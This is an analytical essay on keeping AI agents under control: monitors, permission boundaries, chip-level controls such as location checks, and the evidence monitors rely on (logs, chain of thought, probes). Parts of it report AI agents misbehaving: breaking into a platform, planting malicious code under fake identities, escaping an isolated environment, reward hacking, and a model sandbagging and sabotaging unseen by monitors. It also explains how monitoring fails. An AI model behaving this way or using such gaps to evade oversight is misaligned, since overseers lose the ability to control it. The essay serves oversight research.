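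McCann concludes that no run-time monitor can determine in general whether the next action of an arbitrary program will break the rules. This goes further than the theorem, which, like most of Yampolskiy's arguments, concerns prediction. A monitor that can block actions can wait until the program attempts one. Hamlen and colleagues illustrate this with a rule against writing to the part of a disk that starts the computer. No advance analysis can decide, for every program, whether it will ever write there, but a monitor can enforce the rule by intercepting the write.

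A monitor can also block any action it cannot confirm is safe. It will then block some harmless actions, but the theorem doesn't prevent it from stopping all the harmful ones. Real agents also have limited time and memory, which makes many questions about them decidable in principle. McCann accepts this but replies that there are too many possibilities to search, on the order of M^(N×K) for N tools with M possible settings each, used over K steps. With three tools, ten settings and 1,000 steps, that is 10^3000. This is a good reason not to try to predict every run, but a blocking monitor examines only the steps that the agent attempts.

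McCann partly anticipates the reply about prediction. He says that content filters avoid Rice's theorem by checking outputs one at a time, but face another problem because nobody can write a complete formal definition of "harmful" or "private" for ordinary language. The argument about definitions is stronger, but it doesn't need Rice's theorem.

He proposes separating computation from effects, as the complaints company did with its mail password. Programs can run any computation, but they can affect the world only by submitting structured requests to a single boundary, which performs or denies them. He calls governance "coterminous" when every possible effect passes through the boundary and the permitted building blocks are still sufficient for the system's intended work. The second condition excludes systems that meet the first only because they can do nothing.

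The boundary can always reach a decision because it only checks whether a request carries permission to send email, which is easier than judging whether the email will do harm. If the agent has permission to write to the customer, the boundary will approve a fraudulent refund offer as readily as a helpful apology. McCann acknowledges that a system with a bad policy will faithfully carry it out. His approach therefore moves the problem that he says defeats content filters to whoever writes the policy, rather than solving it. Part of the problem can't be settled in the policy because it depends on the content of each message.

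His point about coverage is stronger. A monitor that watches most routes leaves gaps that add up over a long task, while a boundary that controls every route has no such gaps if the company builds it correctly. But working out what belongs to E is harder than it sounds. In SC Media, Ziv Karliner, co-founder of the vendor Pillar Security, argues that the boundary has to include every system that receives, trusts or acts on an agent's output. Suppose the complaints agent may add notes to a customer's file, and a billing program later reads the notes and pays refunds. By approving a note, the checkpoint has then let through a payment it never checked. Karliner would let an agent that reconciles invoices propose corrections, but would require separate authorisation before it changed a supplier's bank details.

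McCann also says that companies cannot add this kind of boundary to an existing system as a library or a layer of middleware. In 1972, Anderson similarly warned that a system designed without security has little chance of becoming secure by retrofit. McCann's claim seems too strong for agents that act mainly through a short list of tools. The complaints company can leave the agent's code as it is, cut off all but one of the virtual machine's links to the outside, and put the checkpoint on that link. This provides less assurance than McCann's machine-checked proofs, and it depends on isolation, which has sometimes failed in 2026. But it gives the company much of the benefit without a complete rebuild.

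### Guaranteed safe AI

Permission checks do not account for the consequences of an action. The most ambitious proposal for software limits, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), would account for them and still offer something close to proof. It would give AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee made from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces either a proof that the system meets the specification in the modelled world or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it does not.

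For the complaints agent, the world model would describe who can read an email and what they might do with it. The specification might require the chance of a customer's data reaching an unauthorised person to stay below one in a million per task. The verifier would have to show that the agent, or each email it proposes, stays within that limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part on a scale. Specifications range from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (one that would capture everything people might want in every context). An AI monitor that interprets a written policy is close to level 2, where a black-box AI system interprets a specification written in ordinary language. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10, with ordinary testing at levels 1 and 2. For a strong guarantee, Dalrymple and colleagues want at least level 8, where the developer knows how much of the system's possible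 behaviour remains unchecked.

The guarantee is only as good as the world model. If a proof covers n steps and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, confidence that the system will meet the specification in reality is at least

(1 − ε)^n

If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is about 90%, even though the proof is perfect.

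One objection is that the world is too complicated to model this accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if AI systems can plan well enough to be a serious danger, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This last reply is weaker than it looks, because a dangerous plan needs only one route that works, while a guarantee has to cover every route. An AI system might also have an excellent world model that no human can inspect, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and interpretable. They suggest allowing for a range of things people might do, which makes the guarantee more robust but would presumably make the verifier reject more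 useful actions.

Writing the specification is at least as difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a rule against harmful advice from a chatbot would need a very detailed world model, and that people disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable substitute for harm may work in normal conditions and then fail when a capable system optimises for it. They respond that most approaches to AI safety have this difficulty and that AI could help to write and criticise specifications. Both points are fair, but a limit on email recipients avoids most of the difficulty because it doesn't require a definition of harm.

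Their answer on the difficulty of proofs is more convincing. Proving even simple facts about software takes a lot of expert work, but finding a proof is much harder than checking one. An AI system could search for the proof, and a checker of a few hundred lines could confirm it. People would need to trust the checker, but not the AI that found the proof. The checker would meet Anderson's third condition, although the world model and the specification might not.

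Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call guaranteed safe AI "speculative" in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. In their field, the engineering of critical systems such as aircraft, confidence in a component depends on understanding how it works, and they think such understanding is currently infeasible for machine learning. They prefer to trust the AI component as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards, some of which engineers can verify by conventional methods.

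But Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this approach has a gap too. A guard that keeps a self-driving car away from other vehicles has to recognise them, which usually takes machine learning. The complaints agent has a milder version of the same problem. A guard can compare two addresses with a few lines of ordinary code, but it probably needs a language model to detect that an email makes a false promise. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest layers, in which guards that use AI have simpler guards around them, down to components that contain no AI.

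Guaranteed safe AI looks most practical where the rule is narrow. Dalrymple and colleagues mention computers that provably refuse a login without the right credentials and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. These are architectural controls backed by proofs, and they don't require a model of human society. The complaints company could probably get a similar proof for the recipient check in its checkpoint, but it couldn't prove that the agent never harms a customer.

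### Where the monitor sits

McCann objects to monitoring mainly because a monitor is a separate system that watches from outside and may miss things. He writes that a monitor with the authority and the means to block every effect is "no longer a monitor" but a governance boundary. This is a considerable concession to supporters of AI monitoring. Since a blocking monitor's checkpoint is already an architectural control, people who want better monitors and people who want structural limits may be asking for the same thing. They still disagree about whether a fixed rule or an AI system should decide what the checkpoint allows.

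Whatever gives the verdict, the agent must have no connection that bypasses the checkpoint and no password for the tools behind it. Isolation and narrow credentials enforce these conditions. If a company removed them because its monitor performed well, it would lose the guarantee that every action reaches the monitor, which would then cover only the routes someone had remembered to connect.

The company can also use both a rule and a monitor. Schneider showed that when several enforcement mechanisms run together, they enforce all of their rules, because an action goes ahead only if every mechanism allows it. Putting an AI monitor behind the recipient check therefore cannot let through anything that the check would have stopped. The drawback is that either one can wrongly refuse the agent's actions.

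How much the monitor and the one-record token each contribute depends on the harm. Suppose the agent tries to export all 4,000 records and the AI monitor misses 11% of such attempts, as Anthropic's did with dangerous commands. The company would lose an average of 440 records per attempt with the monitor alone, at most one with the token alone, and about a tenth of a record on average with both. The token does nothing to stop an email that promises the right customer a refund she isn't owed, so the company has only the monitor for that harm.

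## Limits built into chips and computing infrastructure

Hardware controls put limits in chips or data centres, where the operator of an AI system can't easily remove them. The complaints company chose its own token, gateway and checkpoint, and could remove them at any time. Someone who stole the agent's model would run it without those controls or the AI monitor.

Chips are a convenient place for limits because few companies make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Large training runs are also hard to hide. They use hundreds or thousands of specialised chips with fast connections for weeks or months, as Shavit (2023) notes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a plan for verifying how laboratories train their models.

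The proposals range from checking a chip's location to switching it off from another country. At the start of December 2026, only the location check was close to general use.

### Finding out where a chip is

US rules restrict which AI chips companies may sell to China, but smugglers evade them. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald says a shell company in Malaysia or another third country usually imports the chips legally, and they then go to China under new labels. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

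Location verification relies on landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places. A server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a signature that it makes using a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, so the time t between message and reply limits the distance d between the server and the chip:

d ≤ c × t / 2

No signal travels faster than light, so if a server's message and the chip's reply take 5 milliseconds in total, the chip is within 750 km of the server. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away. A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network also causes delays, so the scheme needs servers near the places where chips are allowed to be.

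Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for such checks, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) passes on, at third hand, a Georgetown University estimate of about 20 miles at best. Either figure is good enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish two neighbouring data centres. Fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide, according to research cited in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

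NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, already offers a tool of this kind called Fleet Intelligence. A data centre operator installs a small program that reports on its graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. As NVIDIA describes it, each chip signs measurements of its configuration, and an NVIDIA service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. This check runs daily or on demand and is meant to detect tampering with the chip's firmware, the low-level software that runs it. The check works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The design that NVIDIA described in December 2025 used the delay in communicating with the company's servers to estimate a chip's location, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia builds location-check tech to curb smuggling of restricted AI chips*.

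NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence tool was a poor defence against smuggling at first because operators could decline to use it, as Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. It was also continuing to check chips at customers' sites after delivery, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. By NVIDIA's count, the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs. But the company gave no start date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it had disclosed no penalty for customers who refuse.

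Congress was close to requiring a check of this kind. A House committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Chip Security Act* (2025). By November the Senate had put the act into its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to keep the act in the final bill, which Congress still had to pass.

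*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a version that Republican congressman Huizenga (2026) offered to the House in June, would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported AI chips come with a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion. The final wording may differ. The mechanism could be a ping-based location check, regular on-site audits, or periodic statements by a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for. Commerce could demand a report whenever a check failed or somebody appeared to have tampered with the mechanism, and it could waive the rules if they burdened American competitiveness too much. Chips inside the United States would be exempt.

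An exporter could therefore comply without changing the chip. Even the location check is closer to monitoring than to an architectural control, because a smuggled chip keeps working after it fails the check. The check would become a control if, for example, the buyer's next shipment depended on the result.

### Checking what a chip has computed

A chip's location does not show what the chip is doing. Shavit's plan would let an inspector find out whether a laboratory has trained a model that breaks an agreed rule. He assumes the laboratory wants to cheat but will do so only if it can still appear to comply.

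The plan has three parts. First, the firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the chip's memory, including part of the neural network in training, which helps identify the training run. Second, the laboratory keeps a transcript of every run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. When the inspector picks a chip, the laboratory has to produce a transcript for each snapshot, and the two sides check that retraining from the transcript would lead to that snapshot. They work largely with hashes, short codes computed from the files, so that the laboratory doesn't have to reveal its trade secrets. Third, the countries that produce the chips keep a register of them, so that the laboratory can't hide a second stock.

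The inspector doesn't need to look at every chip. If a forbidden run used a share f of the laboratory's chips and the inspector examines n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one that took part is about

1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 chips and uses 500 of them for a forbidden run. Inspecting 100 chips would have a 99.4% chance of exposing the run, if every chip in it kept a usable snapshot. If the run used only 10 chips, the same inspection would find it about one time in ten.

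Shavit's inspectors could learn how much computing a training run used, whether the training data included code for cyberattacks, and how well the finished model scores on chosen tests, but not what the laboratory intends to do with the model. Shavit also acknowledges that once somebody has trained a forbidden model, others can copy its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, without leaving a trace. An inspection months later may lead to a penalty but won't recover the model. Shavit offered the plan as a high-level design with open problems, and NVIDIA's signed records fall far short of it because they verify how a chip is configured, not what it has trained.

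### Chips that need permission to run

Other proposals would disable a chip instead of reporting on it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends pursuing two of them in the near term.

One such limit is offline licensing. A counter in the chip would let it do only the amount of work its current licence allows. The chip would then slow down or stop until its owner loaded a new licence signed by the issuer. A smuggled chip would stop working without anyone having to find it. The chip would reject forged licences because their signatures would be invalid, so its designers would mainly have to protect the counter and the part that checks signatures.

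The other is the "fixed set", in which each chip would exchange data at full speed only with a fixed group of other chips. A buyer with 100 groups of 64 chips could use each group to run a customer-service model, but would struggle to combine them all for one large training run. One way to enforce this is to encrypt the links so that only the members of a group hold the keys. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) includes encrypted cluster formation. The limit would be less effective if developers learned to train large models well over slow connections.

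A more ambitious design could enforce many different rules with the same equipment. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), who include David Dalrymple of the guaranteed safe AI proposal, describe it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report for the British research agency ARIA. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes the design as a tamper-proof box containing the chip and a small supervising processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. The processor would keep the chip within agreed limits and could prove to outsiders that it had done so without revealing the model. This is close to a physical version of Anderson's reference monitor, because the box guards against tampering, the processor is positioned to check every access, and its small size should make it easier to verify.

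None of these three had got beyond the proposal stage in the 2025 papers, and the Chip Security Act would not require them.

Physical shutdown needs no new technology, since a government can cut the power to a data centre on its own territory. Remote shutdown would need a function in the chip, and NVIDIA says of its GPUs that "There is no kill switch." Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists a related idea, geofencing, as a way to limit what a chip does outside set boundaries. Huizenga's text includes a clause stating that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require either one. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, describes this clause as an explicit ban on kill switches. That overstates the clause, which does not forbid the department from requiring them.

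### Operators who would not install a monitor

The main argument for hardware controls over AI monitoring is that they could reach some operators who don't cooperate, because the controls come with the chip. A monitor works only where an operator installs it. A thief can run a stolen model without its monitor, a company in a hurry may decide to go without one, and a government can keep foreign monitors out of its laboratories.

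This limits what better monitors can achieve. If a share q of dangerous activity takes place where a monitor is running, and the monitor stops a share s of that activity, then monitoring stops q × s of all dangerous activity. In the earlier example, the complaints company's monitor stopped about 77% of harmful actions. If 90% of dangerous activity worldwide took place under monitors that good, monitoring would stop about 69% of it. Perfect monitors would stop 90%. The 90% figure is invented and probably too high, because people who intend harm have the least reason to install a monitor.

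Hardware controls also depend on cooperation, but from far fewer parties. A few chip designers and manufacturers, and the governments that regulate them, could impose a condition on thousands of operators. The argument for hardware controls is therefore strongest when an unwilling company has to buy its chips on the open market.

Chip-based control is weaker for a stolen model. Shavit points out that running a model requires much less communication between chips than training it, so a thief may be able to use consumer GPUs, which his plan deliberately exempts. A thief who needs a data centre is easier to restrict, but only if the chips there have built-in controls.

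Whether these limits can constrain another state depends largely on whether it can make or obtain chips outside the scheme. CSIS reports allegations that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. A rival state may also accept verification because it wants the same evidence about everyone else. Shavit cites the START treaties, under which Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles in return for certainty about American ones.

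When a model runs on permitted chips, a monitor is more useful than controls built into the hardware. The complaints agent needs roughly as much computing to email 4,000 records to a stranger as to send an apology with an attachment. A location check or a limit on the size of training runs would give the same result in both cases. Even a full record of the computation would help only if somebody could interpret it, which is a monitor's job.

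Hardware controls can also miss misuse on a much larger scale. Chinese AI developers had been renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, and the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against this on 16 November 2026, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Even a perfect location check would not have detected the practice, because the chips were where they were supposed to be.

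The two approaches could also work together. A regulator might renew a chip's licence only if the chip supplied signed evidence that an approved monitor was running and that the agent could not act without it. This would extend monitoring to unwilling companies, at least on licensed chips. It would not make the monitor better at recognising harm, and it would require proving much more than today's tools can. But in such a scheme, a better monitor would make the hardware control more valuable rather than replace it.

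### Objections to hardware controls

Hardware controls can lag behind AI because chips take years to design and AI changes within months. This is less of a problem for location checks, because the chips already have the necessary parts. A former Intel firmware engineer told AI Frontiers that he didn't think the update needed for these checks would be much work for NVIDIA. This argument doesn't apply to supervising processors or tamper-proof boxes. Huizenga's bill would give the Commerce Department up to two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so they might not arrive until four years after the bill becomes law.

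Some critics doubt that location checks can work on a large scale. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible because chips sit inside servers in opaque, many-layered facilities. According to Eastland, an industry group that includes NVIDIA had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. A tool that covers more than 100,000 GPUs makes these doubts harder to maintain, but so far it covers only customers who chose to take part, and smugglers would not be among them.

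Chips already in use are a harder problem. In 2023 Shavit counted hundreds of thousands of them, many without the necessary security features and some that governments might never find. The Foundation for American Innovation replies that a firmware update could in principle locate chips that have already left the country, and a small team has demonstrated the method on NVIDIA's H100, an older model. But someone has to install the update, and the owner of a smuggled chip has a strong incentive not to. Shavit argues that old chips matter less as newer ones overtake them. That seems right for the largest training runs, but it means waiting for the newer chips to do so.

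Another worry is who holds the controls. A country that could switch off chips abroad could threaten hospitals and banks as well as AI laboratories. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned NVIDIA about possible backdoors. NVIDIA answers that its tool only reads data and that outsiders can inspect the code. That is a reasonable defence of a location check but not of licensing, because a licence is useful only if somebody can withhold it. Supporters of flexible guarantees hope for multilateral control instead. For example, if renewal needed signatures from any three of five countries, no single country could cut off the others, although three acting together could.

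The mechanism may also be open to attack. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* cites the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s as a secure way to encrypt calls while keeping its own access to them. In 1994 an AT&T researcher revealed a major flaw in the chip. Location checks don't require a way to read anyone's data, so the comparison applies better to mechanisms that give an outsider access to the chip.

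Physical access is the bigger difficulty, because a smuggler may have a chip in a workshop for years, whereas the complaints agent never touches the computer that confines it. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone holding the chip may be able to extract its secret key. They propose identifying each GPU by its small physical peculiarities, and their method identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. Those tests don't establish how it would perform across a large fleet or against a determined government. A control may still be worth having if defeating it costs more than the chip is worth to a smuggler, and Huizenga's text sensibly calls for estimates of the cost of defeating the stronger mechanisms at scale.

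Better algorithms could eventually undermine controls on training even if nobody tampers with a chip. If a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today and the number halves every year, it will take 1,250 after three years, and a rule that applies only to runs on 2,000 chips or more will no longer cover it. Shavit replies that the most advanced models, which society has had the least time to prepare for, will probably still need the most computing. This is plausible, but it applies only to the newest models, and an older model is just as dangerous when it takes fewer chips to train. Regulators could lower the threshold each year, but they would have to inspect more and more harmless work. After seven years, the model in the example would take about 78 chips, and inspectors who examined 100 of a laboratory's 10,000 chips would find a run that small only slightly more than half the time.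 A group that wanted to keep the run secret would also be unlikely to install a monitor.

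## What a monitor can see

A monitor's value depends first on the evidence it receives. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, uses "monitorability" in its usual sense: how well observers can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and any other available evidence. Monitorability therefore depends partly on the system being monitored, so the same monitor may work well with one system and badly with another.

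AI agents leave far more evidence than people do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that their logs, chains of thought and internal activity make their work easier to audit than equivalent human work, and that developers can watch them continuously, which human employees would not accept. But most of this advantage depends on how today's models work, which developers may change.

### Actions and logs

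An action monitor receives the commands that an agent sends to its tools and the results that come back. It returns a score or a flag, often with a short explanation. At action 600 of the complaints task, it would receive the stranger's address, the text of the email and an attachment with 4,000 rows. This evidence is useful because it doesn't rely on the agent's own account of its actions. The agent can't send the file without giving the mail tool a command.

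Action monitoring has caught serious misbehaviour. In one of AISI's tests, a model tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented fake identities to influence its maintainer. Standard security monitoring caught this, according to *Rogue AI agents*, an essay by an interpretability researcher. This was a fairly easy case because planting malicious code looks bad whatever the reason for it.

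Other actions are harder to interpret. AISI's Jordan Taylor describes action-only monitoring as a floor for oversight, which works when harmful actions are obviously incriminating. Emailing 4,000 records to a stranger meets that condition. But when the agent marks a complaint as resolved, the log entry is the same whether it solved the customer's problem or closed the case to improve its own figures.

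The log may also be incomplete. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients. Recording every model call, reasoning step and exchange between agents would cost too much, and the data is spread among companies that don't share it. For the complaints agent, the model's developer, the mail provider and the couriers might each hold part of the record.

OpenAI has addressed part of this problem inside its own network. On 29 October 2026 it described a monitoring system with several layers. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that the last layer, used for sensitive work, is an automated investigation that compares the agent's transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person. If the transcript contained only a parcel lookup but the network record showed a large upload, the mismatch would itself be a reason for alarm.

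Even when logs are complete, somebody has to read them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The outside researchers who investigated had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they warned had much worse judgement than people. One of the researchers said the agents' reports often missed key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

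### Chain of thought

Many monitors also receive the agent's chain of thought. Before action 600, the complaints agent might write that the courier could sort out the delays faster with the whole customer list, or that it was following an instruction on a web page to send the records. The email would be the same in both cases, but the company could tell from the reasoning whether the agent was overeager or hijacked. The monitor could also detect the problem before the agent wrote the email.

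*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper presented in 2026, found that monitors did better when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions. It also found that leading models were generally, but not perfectly, monitorable, and that longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor. A company can choose between a large model that reasons briefly and a small one that matches its abilities by reasoning at length. The paper found that the small model was easier to monitor but used more computing power overall. Asking the agent follow-up questions, and giving the monitor the reasoning behind the agent's answers, also helped.

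Taylor lists reward hacking among the problems that developers detect this way. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as closing complaints unread. In September 2026, OpenAI's system also flagged within 15 minutes that a model in training had reached the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

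An AI reviewer that reads both reasoning and tool use probably made the September catch. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI's most advanced training runs go straight to this reviewer, without an earlier check of the model's internal activity. If this arrangement was already in place in September, the catch is evidence for reading reasoning and actions together, though it doesn't establish that the reasoning exposed the model.

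Chain-of-thought monitoring works only if the model does its important reasoning in words and those words reflect what drives its actions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and elsewhere, warned that both conditions might be temporary. Because this monitoring misses some misbehaviour, the paper recommended using it in addition to existing safety methods.

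Training can make a model's chain of thought less useful to a monitor. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks acceptable, it may learn to write acceptable reasoning and behave as before. Developers could try to avoid this by never training on the chain of thought. However, the *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, notes that process supervision, which rewards good steps as well as good results, might make models safer and might require such training. The brief leaves open whether the gain could be worth the loss of monitorability.

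The other threat is the latent reasoning architecture, in which a model works through a problem in its internal state without writing down the steps. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) described claims that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, does part of its reasoning this way. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said that the original report had caused undue alarm and that OpenAI had limited its use of the design.

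Outsiders can't easily settle such a dispute. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, has proposed that independent evaluators verify how much reasoning each company's leading models can do without writing it down. The evaluators would interview employees, who could also tell them if the company had made false statements, so the company wouldn't have to reveal its designs. The proposal includes internal prototypes, which seems right, because a company may use a model on its own systems long before outsiders hear of it.

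### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it said the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed the model to escape notice, the monitors missed its intentional underperformance in tests and some of its sabotage.

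According to OpenAI, the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which the company told it to do so. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning, and it thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That would fit the finding that longer chains of thought are easier to monitor.

But Astra's system card, the technical document released with it, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", and OpenAI's standard evaluations showed it too, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI attributes the decrease to Astra writing out its reasoning less often than earlier models, which the company did not intend, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*. This is probably only part of the cause. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the system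 card reports lower monitorability at most output lengths, so Astra seems to reveal less even when it writes as much as Sol.

OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. The fall in monitorability makes this figure hard to interpret, because the number of flags depends on both how much a model misbehaves and how much of that misbehaviour the monitor catches. In a hypothetical case where both models misbehaved equally often, but the monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and 40% of Astra's, Astra would still receive half as many flags. OpenAI's other alignment tests also favoured Astra, so some of the improvement is probably real, but the flags alone can't show how much.

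Measurements of monitorability can also be unreliable. In one common type of test, a model receives an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, and the monitor has to determine whether the model completed the harmful one. Researchers need to know the right answer to score the monitor. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* argues that they often rely on rules of thumb, which produce wrong labels and make the estimate less reliable. Small differences between models may therefore mean little. A large fall in monitorability is more convincing when a developer reports it about its own new product, since the developer had a commercial reason not to find one. Pachocki expects monitoring of models' reasoning to keep getting harder.

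### Internal states

White-box methods examine the activity inside a model's neural network, which developers can record even when the model writes nothing down. The simplest tool is a linear probe. At a given moment, the activity in one layer of the network is a long list of numbers, h. The probe turns the list into a score between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · h + b)

The weights w and the constant b come from training the probe on labelled examples, such as passages in which a model lies and passages in which it tells the truth. The function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. A high score means the activity resembles the lying examples. The calculation takes little compute because the network has already produced the numbers in h.

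Developers already use probes on real traffic. *AI safety at the frontier*, a series of research summaries, compared the methods of Anthropic and Google DeepMind in January 2026. Anthropic's probes use every layer of the network and examine both the user's request and the model's answer to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They held up well when testers attacked them. Google DeepMind's probes use one middle layer and examine only the request to detect cyberattacks, which are harder to distinguish from legitimate work. Known techniques for getting round a model's safeguards still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method in that comparison. Both companies' probes were meant to detect people misusing a model, and they may not help against a model that pursues its own goals.

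OpenAI does use probes to look for misalignment. They screen much of its traffic and pass anything suspicious to the AI reviewer. The company is still evaluating whether they recognise kinds of misalignment that it doesn't already know about, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. If the probes miss some kind of misbehaviour completely, the chance that at least one of k instances reaches the reviewer is

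1 − 0.95^k

If a company reviews a random 5% of a model's activity, its chance of seeing at least one instance of a behavior is 5% if the behavior occurs once, about 40% if it occurs 10 times and about 90% if it occurs 45 times. Random sampling is therefore a good way to discover behavior that a model repeats often, but the company would probably miss something terrible that the model did only once.

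Probes depend on the model representing an idea such as deception in a stable pattern that people can identify and label. Further training may shift that pattern, making a probe trained on the old one less accurate without any obvious sign of failure. Experts also disagree about how far models will develop concepts that people don't have, and nobody could supply the labelled examples needed to train a probe for those.

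More ambitious tools try to put a model's internal activity into words. A later issue of *AI safety at the frontier* describes one that helped auditors find hidden problems in a model without access to its training data. But interpreting a single moment of activity takes a lot of computation, and the descriptions need independent checks, so the tool is better suited to examining a model before release than to monitoring all 1,000 actions of a complaints task.

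### How long the evidence will last

AISI's report *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) tries to forecast what will happen to this evidence. It draws on a review of the research literature and interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, governments, non-profits and universities. The report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could degrade and concludes that the present foundations of oversight are likely to erode unless somebody intervenes.

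Each of the main threats has a rating for likelihood and another for severity. A likelihood rating of "likely" means a 55–75% chance that the problem will reach the stated severity before AI research and development is fully automated. Severity ranges from low to extremely high, and the top rating means the problem would seriously compromise a source of evidence and leave no clear substitute. The ratings don't cover systems far more capable than people, for which the outlook would presumably be worse.

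The overall forecast can hold even if no single threat is certain. If three independent problems each had a 55% chance of making the chain of thought less reliable as evidence, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 91%. That calculation overstates the risk because the real problems are not independent, and larger training runs could cause several of them at once. The ratings are also expert judgements, and the experts disagreed on basic questions, including whether latent reasoning will become dominant and whether monitoring and blocking actions would be enough to prevent harm if it did.

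*Loss of Oversight* treats white-box methods as the most natural fallback if chains of thought become less informative, but finds them too immature to compensate. Simple probes are starting to be used, but more advanced techniques are not ready for work on which safety broadly depends. Agents' memories could also become harder to monitor. Today's systems store notes and send each other messages in text, which a monitor can read, but future ones might store them as lists of numbers.

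UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* says that existing techniques still mostly work well on today's systems, and Taylor personally thinks that models that deliberately do something bad can usually be caught. But developers don't routinely track many of the properties that monitoring depends on, so some of the loss could go unnoticed. AISI has since begun to track them in its tests of new models. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected. This is stronger evidence than the interviews because it comes from testing actual models.

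The complaints company's one-record token works whether or not anyone can follow the agent's reasoning, so it would work equally well after an upgrade to a less monitorable model. A monitor's catch rate might fall after the same upgrade. If the company had removed the token because the monitor performed well, it would have to retest the monitor with every new model before using that model with real customers.

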